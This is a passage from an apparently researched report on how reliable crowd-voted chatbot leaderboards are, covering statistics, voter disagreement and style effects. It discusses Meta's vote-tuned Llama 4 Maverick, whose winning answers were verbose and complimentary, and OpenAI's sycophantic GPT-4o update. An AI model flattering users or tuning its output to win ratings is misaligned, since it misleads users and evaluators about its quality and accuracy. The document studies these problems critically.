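| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues consider this agreement high and take it as evidence that the votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won so often that much of the agreement could be due to chance. Leaving ties aside, the voters and expert 1 would agree by chance on about 75% of the battles against Llama-2-13B, and they actually agreed on 72.8%. Cohen's kappa, calculated the same way, ranges from about −0.07 to 0.42 for the four comparisons between voters and experts, and is 0.51 and 0.16 for the two between the experts.

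The win rates are better evidence, since voters and experts all clearly preferred GPT-4 Turbo. However, the study only shows that voters can recognize a much better model. Differences at the top of today's leaderboard are far smaller, and the founders did not test whether experts would agree with voters about those.

Voters also preferred GPT-4 Turbo less strongly than the experts did. Converted to Arena points, its lead over Llama-2-13B would be about 250 based on the voters' choices and 370 based on expert 1's. The researchers attribute most of the extra disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

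They also tested the confidence intervals on simulated votes, and the intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should. But the simulated voters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the test couldn't show whether real voters follow it too.

The researchers also tested a method for detecting people who vote without caring about the answers. They picked 25 users who typed nonsense or repeated themselves and 25 normal users, then compared each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. At a strict setting, the method caught 13 of the 25 bad users and wrongly flagged one normal user. At a looser setting, it caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight normal users.

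### What the score leaves out

An Arena score doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. The experts needed several minutes and a search engine to check each pair of answers, and most visitors presumably don't check that carefully. A confident answer with an invented fact can therefore win. Chiang and colleagues also say their study concerns helpfulness and overlooks safety.

The score also doesn't show how good a model is in absolute terms, and it can change when the model doesn't. The same version of GPT-4 Turbo had 1217 points in December 2023 and 1313 in November 2026. The Arena changed its scale and methods between those dates, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model's answers got better.

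## How stable the Arena's ranking is

The Arena's confidence intervals show how much a score might change with another sample of votes from the same people. The ranking can also be unstable because a few unusual votes can decide which model comes first, and because different groups of people can prefer different models.

### How many votes a comparison needs

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for how many votes a comparison of two models needs for 90% power. The number depends on the preference margin δ, how far the true share of votes for one model is from one half. Lee leaves out ties.

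With n votes between two closely matched models, the observed share has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). The difference is significant at the 5% level if the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. Chance will sometimes push the observed share below the true one, so for 90% power the true share must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond that threshold:

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

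Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

A model that wins 56% of votes has a margin of 0.06, so it takes about 730 votes to detect its advantage reliably. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of votes needed. The table applies the rule to gaps between Arena scores, assuming no ties.

| Gap in Arena points | Expected share of votes | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 130 |
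| 50 | 57.1% | 520 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,200 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 51,000 |

The Bradley-Terry fit also uses results against shared opponents, so the Arena doesn't need 12,700 votes for every pair of models. If A and B are each compared with many other models of similar strength, the errors in their two scores add up. Each model therefore needs about 25,400 votes to resolve a gap of 10 points, twice as many as in a direct comparison, but those votes count towards every comparison that involves the model. For 100 models, pooling takes about 1.3 million votes, while testing all 4,950 pairs separately would take 63 million. This reduction depends on the Bradley-Terry model being a good approximation.

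Even with pooling, the top models are hard to rank. The leading model in November 2026 had only 4,273 votes and was 7 points ahead of second place. Two models with that many votes each would have to be about 24 points apart for a test to distinguish them reliably.

Two models can differ in quality even when a test finds "no significant difference" between them. If a model's true share of the votes is 56%, a test with 100 votes will miss its advantage about 78% of the time. Lee recommends calling such a comparison underpowered and reporting the smallest margin it could have detected. With 500 votes, for example, an evaluator can reliably detect a share of about 57% or more.

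Lee also suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin before deciding how many more to collect. So few votes give only a rough estimate, which limits the pilot's usefulness. If 28 of 50 voters choose a model, its share is 56%, but the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the full comparison might need fewer than 70 votes or many thousands.

The rule also assumes that votes are independent. Suppose every two votes have a small correlation ρ, perhaps because a fault on the site favours one model. If n₀ independent votes would have been enough, the number needed is now

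n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

For a margin of 0.05, n₀ is about 1,050. A correlation of 0.0001 between votes raises the number needed to about 1,170. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because an error that all votes share does not average out. Lee looked for correlation among votes on the same prompt and found almost none. However, more than 99.9% of prompts occurred only once for a given pair of models, so few votes could be compared. The check also doesn't cover correlation between votes by the same person.

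### How often margins are small

Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive Arena votes each. In six of them (17.6%), the margin was 0.10 or less, so neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. The median margin of these six was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect. Across all 34 pairs the median was 0.321, which takes only 26.

Six pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and they are weak evidence about today's top models, which are much closer together. In November 2026, the margin between any two of the top 15 models, calculated from their scores, was below 0.05.

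Voters may not have a clear preference even when they can check the answers. On BigCodeArena, people can run two models' programs before choosing between them, yet 27 of 66 pairs of models had a margin of 0.10 or less. However, the analysis included pairs with as few as 10 votes, which is too few to measure a margin well.

Lee tested a two-stage method for reducing the number of votes needed to compare two models. The evaluator first collects a few votes on each type of prompt, then collects the rest on the types where the margin between the models is largest. This can work if a few types account for most of the difference. Lee proves that if the difference is spread over many types, no method does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is.

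The Arena seems to be in the second situation. When Lee replayed past votes, grouped into broad types such as language, the two-stage method did not increase power on average and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions, it increased average power over 15 pairs from 6.7% to 8.1%, which is still very low. Focusing on selected prompts also changes what the evaluation measures, since results vary by topic. Choosing which models to pair, a different method, did reduce the number of votes needed in the Arena founders' simulations.

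Lee suggests using curated questions when votes are scarce, arguing that they produce clearer differences than the Arena's open-ended prompts. The evidence is mixed. At the same number of votes, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench, but the median margin was smaller there (0.285) than on the Arena (0.321), and the two sets of models differed.

### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues tested how few votes they would have to remove to change the leader. They could not try every combination, since 57,477 votes contain 1.65 billion pairs alone, so they estimated each vote's influence, which is how much the gap between two models would change if that vote counted slightly less.

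A surprising result changes a model's score more than an expected one. If the fitted scores imply that a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a win barely raises its score, but a loss lowers it nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent would.

To test first place, the researchers started with the model whose score was closest to the leader's. They removed the votes estimated to contribute most to the leader's advantage, up to a set number, and refitted the ranking. If the order stayed the same, they moved on to the next closest model. The estimates are approximate but the refit is exact, so every reversal they report is real. They may have missed some, in which case even fewer removals would be enough.

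Removing two of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the second-place version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which model was in fifth place.

| Data | Judge | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
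| Chatbot Arena | Model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web apps) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-Bench's ranking was much more stable than the rest. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because experts judged the answers and the questions were carefully designed. But MT-Bench included only six models, so the top two are likely to be further apart.

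Rankings based on human votes were about as fragile as those based on model judges. They were usually slightly more fragile on Chatbot Arena, but were less fragile on MT-Bench.

### What the removals mean

Removing the most influential votes is very different from drawing another random sample. Suppose A beats B by 5,100 votes to 4,900. The 95% interval for A's share runs from 50.02% to 51.98%, so the lead is just significant. Removing 201 of A's wins, about 2% of all votes, puts B ahead. With 100 times as many votes and the same 51% share, the interval is a tenth as wide, but removing about 2% of the votes still reverses the order because A's lead is still 2% of the votes.

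Randomly removed wins and losses largely cancel out. Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, nearly 300 times as many as in the worst case, and the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In every other row of the table, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials.

A defender of the ranking can therefore say that ordinary chance rarely changes it this much, and that two versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores should count as tied, which is what the Arena's confidence intervals are for. When Huang and colleagues ranked the models by those intervals, it took 29 removals to change the group in first place. Sports rankings can be just as sensitive. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top NBA team, but few people would conclude that the games are meaningless.

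These are good reasons to read the leaderboard in tiers rather than conclude that the model in first place is better than the one in second. Researchers have also shown that people can change the top of the ranking by manipulating votes.

### When voters disagree

If groups of voters want different things, a single ranking can misstate their preferences no matter how many votes the Arena collects. Suppose there are three groups, and everyone within a group ranks the models in the same order.

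| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 30% | C | A | B |

Suppose model A beats model B with 70% of the votes, B beats model C with 70%, and C beats A with 60%. If each pair receives the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry fit puts A about 23 points above B, and B about 23 points above C. It predicts that A will win 57% of votes against C, but A wins 40%. The ranking has A first and C last, although most voters prefer C to A.

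*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the ranking with a lottery that gives each model a probability. In a maximal lottery, the probabilities are set so that a model drawn at random has an expected vote share of at least one half against any opponent. Such a lottery always exists. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. In rock-paper-scissors, each option gets a third.

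Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the idea with invented preferences for English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users. Each number below is the vote share of the row's model minus its opponent's share, so 0.6 means the row's model wins 80% to 20%.

| | English, against 1 | English, against 2 | English, against 3 | Spanish, against 1 | Spanish, against 2 | Spanish, against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
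| Model 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Model 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Among English speakers, Model 1 beats both others, so the maximal lottery always picks it. Among Spanish speakers the models form a cycle, and each gets a probability of 1/3.

With pooled votes, the lottery can change abruptly when the sizes of the groups change. With 55% English speakers, Model 1 still beats both rivals and gets a probability of 1. With 45%, Model 3 narrowly beats Model 1, and the probabilities become about 0.48 each for Models 1 and 3 and 0.05 for Model 2.

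A robust lottery is meant to prevent this. It maximizes its worst result against any opponent under any group's votes. In the example, it picks Model 1 with probability 2/3 and Model 2 with probability 1/3. Model 2 is included because it beats Model 3, the only model that beats Model 1.

| Lottery | Lowest expected share, English | Lowest expected share, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Always Model 1 | 50% | 20% |
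| Each model equally often | 30% | 50% |
| Robust lottery | 40% | 40% |

In the general version of the method, evaluators can set how far the mix of groups might shift from the mix in the data. If they allow no shift, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. Adding a weaker version of an existing model doesn't change its rivals' probabilities, though it can change their mean win rates in HELM Lite.

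A lottery is less useful to someone who wants to choose a single model, and it doesn't rank the models outside the top group. A company that knows which language a user speaks also has a simpler solution, which is to choose a model for each language instead of compromising between them.

### Differences between languages

Khalaf and colleagues applied their method to 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models, collected between April and July 2025. The public data do not identify voters, so the researchers grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. About 71% of the votes were on English prompts, and the rest were on Polish, Russian or Chinese ones.

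The ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No other model beat it in the pooled votes, so there was no cycle at the top. The most cautious robust lottery divided its weight among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes the researchers had set aside for testing, robust lotteries did better in the worst-served language and slightly worse in the best-served ones.

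This test on separate votes is the study's best evidence that language matters, stronger than its examples of disagreement between languages. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly drawn language groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. For instance, English voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while voters in the other three languages preferred Gemini. But these comparisons rest on 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and only 5 Chinese. The researchers also picked the five most extreme pairs from 253 possible pairs, and some pairs will look extreme by chance.

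In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted one ranking to 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from the same period, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They made the stronger claim that this ranking is largely misleading, but several of their arguments are weaker than they look.

In the Arena, 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that for each of them someone made the opposite choice between the same two models. This can happen even when one model is clearly preferred. If A beats B by 64 votes to 36, 72 of the 100 votes cancel. The ranking gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about a tenth of votes. A prediction of 70% requires a gap of about 147 Arena points, and the Arena often paired models that were closer than that.

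Moondra and colleagues also say that the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable. On May 4, 2026, these models were within 50 points of one another. They convert a 50-point gap to a win probability of 53%, but the correct figure on the Arena's scale is 57%. About 2,900 direct votes would be enough to detect even a 53% share, so a small gap does not by itself make two models indistinguishable.

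The Arena's ranking varies by language. When the researchers fitted separate rankings for each language family, the top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4, which was third overall, came last among 52 models in the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Scores also spread much further apart within languages than within random groups of votes, which suggests that people who write in the same language agree more.

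However, some of the groups had as few as 50 votes. Fifty-two models form 1,326 possible pairs, so most pairs in such a group have no votes. A ranking can then fit nearly every vote by giving some models extremely high or low scores, even if the votes are mostly noise. Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, so they could not tell real preferences from overfitting.

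The same problem affects the proposed solution, a small collection of rankings in place of one. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking in the collection gives the actual winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single ranking. But this measure is very generous, because one can pick whichever ranking fits after seeing the vote. Any ranking with large gaps between the models, together with its reverse, would cover every vote.

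### Who the voters are

The Arena's voters may also differ from other chatbot users in ways other than language. They choose to take part, so a large number of votes doesn't make the sample representative. Suppose a model wins 60% of votes from younger people and 45% from older people. If 80% of the votes come from younger people, the model wins 57% overall, but it would win 52.5% if each group cast half the votes.

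If researchers know who the voters are, they can weight each group by its share of the population. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, using HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 models. They work at Prolific, which recruits people for research and so has a commercial interest in showing that recruited raters matter. The study recruited 23,404 paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics.

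Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to two anonymous models at once. They then picked the better model, or called a tie, on four qualities and overall. The statistical model resembles Bradley-Terry but handles ties explicitly. It gives each language model a general strength plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers weighted the results to match census data.

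Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom.

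Some of this movement is probably noise. Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, which is only about 130 to 190 per model, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should affect age, politics and ethnicity about equally. The larger shifts by age therefore probably reflect real differences in taste.

The ranking also depended on what Petrova and colleagues asked. Grok 3 ranked second for performing tasks and reasoning but eighth for communication style. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% for the overall choice. An overall vote may therefore be a poor measure of whether people find a model trustworthy.

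Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in HUMAINE, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It also ranked first when Moondra and colleagues fitted a ranking to Arena votes, so paid participants and volunteers agreed on the leader. They agreed less on other models. DeepSeek V3 came second in HUMAINE and Magistral Medium was in the group just behind it, but neither was in the top ten of the Arena ranking. This may be due to the different voters, the longer conversations or the different selection of models. HUMAINE covers only two countries, so it cannot show whether the leader would change elsewhere.

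## Llama 4 Maverick: a model tuned to win votes

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417. This put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, as The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

The score belonged to a different version of Maverick from the one people could download. Meta had attributed it to "an experimental chat version", which its fine print described as "optimized for conversationality". Users had already noticed that Maverick behaved differently on the Arena than elsewhere. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Llama 4* (2025), called the Arena version's character "juvenile" and the downloadable version "quite smart".

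Two days after the release, the Arena said that Meta had misread its policy and should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In the same statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the Arena said it would publish more than 2,000 of the model's battles, add the downloadable version to the site and update its rules. By April 12, the downloadable version ranked 32nd, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

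Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the Arena's rules. By the end of April, the Arena said it published a score only for the model a company releases. Willison (2025) objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that companies could still test many private variants, 27 in Meta's case, and release the one that voters liked best.

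Voters preferred the experimental version to most other models, and nothing suggests that its score of 1417 was miscounted. The mistake was using that score to advertise a different model. A rule about which model gets listed can prevent this, but it doesn't address why voters liked the experimental version so much.

The downloadable version's 32nd place doesn't prove that it was a poor model either. On an index of seven standard tests from the company Artificial Analysis, it scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used model that also did badly on the Arena. It was much weaker at understanding long stories, answering 28.1% of questions correctly on texts of 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

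### What the winning answers looked like

The Decoder found that in the published battles, the experimental Maverick's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents' and often contained emoticons. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, gives an extreme example in which the model answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but never gave the time.

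Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured how the two versions of Maverick differed. For each pair of answers, a model judge decided which one showed a trait more, or that neither did. They then calculated

strength = κ × (share of pairs in which the judge chose one answer)

where κ is Cohen's kappa between the judge's choices and a rule that always picks the Arena version. A strength of 1 means that the Arena version showed the trait more in every pair, and −1 means that it always showed it less.

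| Trait | Strength, Arena version against public version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold or italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user more | 0.92 |
| Follows the requested format better | −0.14 |

A strength of 0.92 means that the Arena version was more complimentary in at least 92% of pairs. It was also slightly worse at following formatting instructions, so a model can move up the Arena's ranking while getting worse at part of what users ask for.

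It is harder to establish whether the winning answers were also less accurate. For Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, a reporter read the battles and found that voters consistently chose answers that were often wrong. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. But the company has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers are unreliable, and even careful readers can disagree about two answers of similar quality. A controlled experiment from 2023 provides better evidence.

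### How a confident tone hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first tested which errors affect people's ratings. One group of paid crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten types of error, such as repetition or false statements, and another group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most. Factual errors had much less effect, as did misstatements of information in the request.

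The crowdworkers also had trouble judging one type of error at a time. The researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers marked these irrelevant answers as less factual, even though the facts in them were as true as before. This looks like the halo effect that others found in ratings of essays.

For the main experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions about tone. One was to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Another was to respond assertively and persuasively, and two more were to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then checked 1,500 answers for errors and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

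| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most errors, and tone misled them about which answers had more. They found the fewest in assertive answers and the most in cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many in assertive answers as in cautious ones. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

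With only about 60 checked answers per instruction, the difference between the researchers' own rates for cautious and assertive answers could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. Arena voters may well miss even more, since nobody asks them to look anything up.

People also gave assertive answers higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality across all answers. This doesn't prove that a confident tone causes higher ratings, because a better answer may also sound more confident. The cautious instruction produced the lowest-rated answers, but it also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which would lower ratings regardless of tone.

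If people reward confidence, training a model on their preferences could make it more confident without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2, an earlier Meta model trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. Its answers sounded more assertive than other models' answers of the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

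In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Later evidence from real votes

Findeis and colleagues applied their strength measure to general Arena votes too. Here it describes how far voters' choices match a trait.

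| Rewarded traits | Strength | Penalized traits | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

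These effects are modest. If the judge had found a difference in structure in every pair, a strength of 0.17 would mean that voters picked the more structured answer 58.5% of the time. The table also does not prove that voters care more about length than about truth. A trait's strength is low when few pairs differ in it, and two answers probably differ in length more often than in correctness. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that judged correctness, can also miss errors.

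In MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts compared the same answers, experts also clearly favoured longer answers, though a little less than non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo did. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo.

The evidence on flattery is weaker. The experimental Maverick typically complimented the user, but this is not among the five traits that Arena voters reward most. Enthusiasm does seem to help. In April 2025, the Arena used a language model to sort answers by tone, from very negative to very positive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives an example of a very positive answer, a reply to a trivia question about an actor's dog. It calls the question "delightful", uses six emojis and ends with "Happy fact-hunting!" Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time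 and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them.

The largest recent study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 votes, excluding ties, on French conversations from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It estimated how much an answer's odds of winning rise when the difference in a feature between it and its opponent increases by one standard deviation. It examined the formatting features one at a time, then together, and finally with length and language added.

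| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

The estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more headings, lists and bold text than a short one, so the estimate for a feature tested alone also reflects the effects of the others. In the last column, the effect of lists is no longer statistically significant. Greater length raised the odds by 8.3%, and a more varied vocabulary by 16.8%.

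An 11% increase in the odds turns an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of about 18 Arena points. That matters at the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close together.

### Style control

The Arena had tried to correct for such effects before Maverick. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds the differences between two answers' style to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that A beats B becomes

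P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + Σ γₖzₖ))

Here β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, zₖ is the difference between the two answers in style feature k, and γₖ is the weight of that feature. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each one, if the two answers have the values f_A and f_B,

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), divided by its standard deviation over all votes

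Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

A program fits the strengths and the style weights to the votes at the same time. It can separate the two because a model's answers vary in style. If model A does better against model B when A's answer is unusually long, the program attributes that advantage to length.

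Suppose model A's answers have 600 tokens and model B's have 200. The relative difference is 400/800 = 0.5, and if the standard deviation is 0.25, z is 2. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, so length adds about 0.5 to the exponent. Even if the two models are equally strong, A then has a 62% chance of winning. If A does win 62% of the votes, the ordinary ranking puts it about 85 points ahead of B, while the style-controlled ranking puts them level.

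Length had by far the largest weight, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, for the same reason that the French estimates depend on which features are included.

The adjustment changed some ranks considerably. In 2024, models could share a rank.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
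|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These changes fit a common complaint of the time, that small, chatty models ranked too high and Anthropic's models too low.

Style control lowered the experimental Maverick only slightly, from second place to fifth. Its score dropped to 1307, but other leading models must have lost points too, or its rank would have fallen further. The regression had no term for enthusiasm or compliments, so any votes gained through them still counted towards the model's strength.

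The Arena therefore added tone and the number of emojis to the regression later that month. With these included, the experimental Maverick and Grok 3 dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. The weight for emojis was close to zero, so emojis alone may have won Maverick few votes. But the regression can only adjust for features that someone has thought to include, and companies can tune their models on others.

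Style control also cannot distinguish useful formatting from decoration. A numbered list helps someone assembling a bookshelf but clutters a reply to "what time is it?", and style control counts both lists the same way. LMSYS also notes that explaining the reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better. If voters reward the better explanation, the regression may attribute their votes to length and unfairly lower a thorough model's score. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to separate the effects of style from those of quality. Such a trial could show people the same content with and without formatting.

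When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting, length and language in the French data, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. Yet their statistical model classified only slightly more votes correctly with all the controls (64.2%) than with formatting alone (63.5%). The researchers also compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measure capability better. They recommend publishing both versions, which seems right, since readers could then at least see when a model's position depends heavily on how style is treated.

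### The GPT-4o update

In the same month, OpenAI had a similar problem outside the Arena. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

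OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company had already conceded in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

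OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. The standard evaluation results looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. This test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as on side-by-side preferences, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please the people rating it.

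Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because signals from users were positive, and later called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

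## The dispute over private testing on the Arena

In late April 2025, about three weeks after Meta released Llama 4, 13 researchers published an audit of the Arena called *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They had assembled records of about 2 million battles and leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 providers. They claimed that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best, that the same companies received most of the Arena's data, that training on that data improves a model's results, and that the Arena had quietly retired most of its models.

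Eight of the 13 auditors worked at Cohere, a Canadian company that competes with those providers and had submitted several models to the Arena. Its latest model ranked 19th at the time, according to the news site The Logic. The auditors disclosed this interest. They say the work began after Cohere noticed that its model Aya Expanse appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models, and contacted the Arena in November 2024 to ask why. In those discussions they learned that some providers were testing several versions privately.

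### Finding the hidden models

Unreleased models appear on the Arena under code names such as "kronus" or "gremlin". To find out who owned them, the auditors ran a script that visited the site from January to March 2025 and asked the models in each battle to identify themselves. It collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The Arena discards votes from such conversations, and the script voted only for ties, so it should hardly have affected the ranking.

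The auditors attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and 4 to Cohere, and found none from academic labs. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images.

A model can misidentify itself, and some of the Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Seven of Meta's 27 models gave only one to four usable answers each. But the other 20 each named Meta or Llama at least eight times, and LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, did not dispute the count.

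The Arena disputed that the practice was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It had published rules for testing unreleased models on March 1, 2024, and said that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It said large labs submit more models because they develop more. Since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The auditors say that Cohere had never tested privately before then, and that it submitted its variants on the main leaderboard to measure the benefits of doing so.

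The Arena is right that private testing was public knowledge. However, it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants, so the existing policy evidently didn't make this clear. A small lab could have read the rules in 2024 without realizing that it could enter 27 versions. The auditors show that companies used private testing very unequally, but they don't show that the Arena turned anyone away.

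### One model, two scores

In March 2025, the auditors submitted two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling the Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The auditors also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

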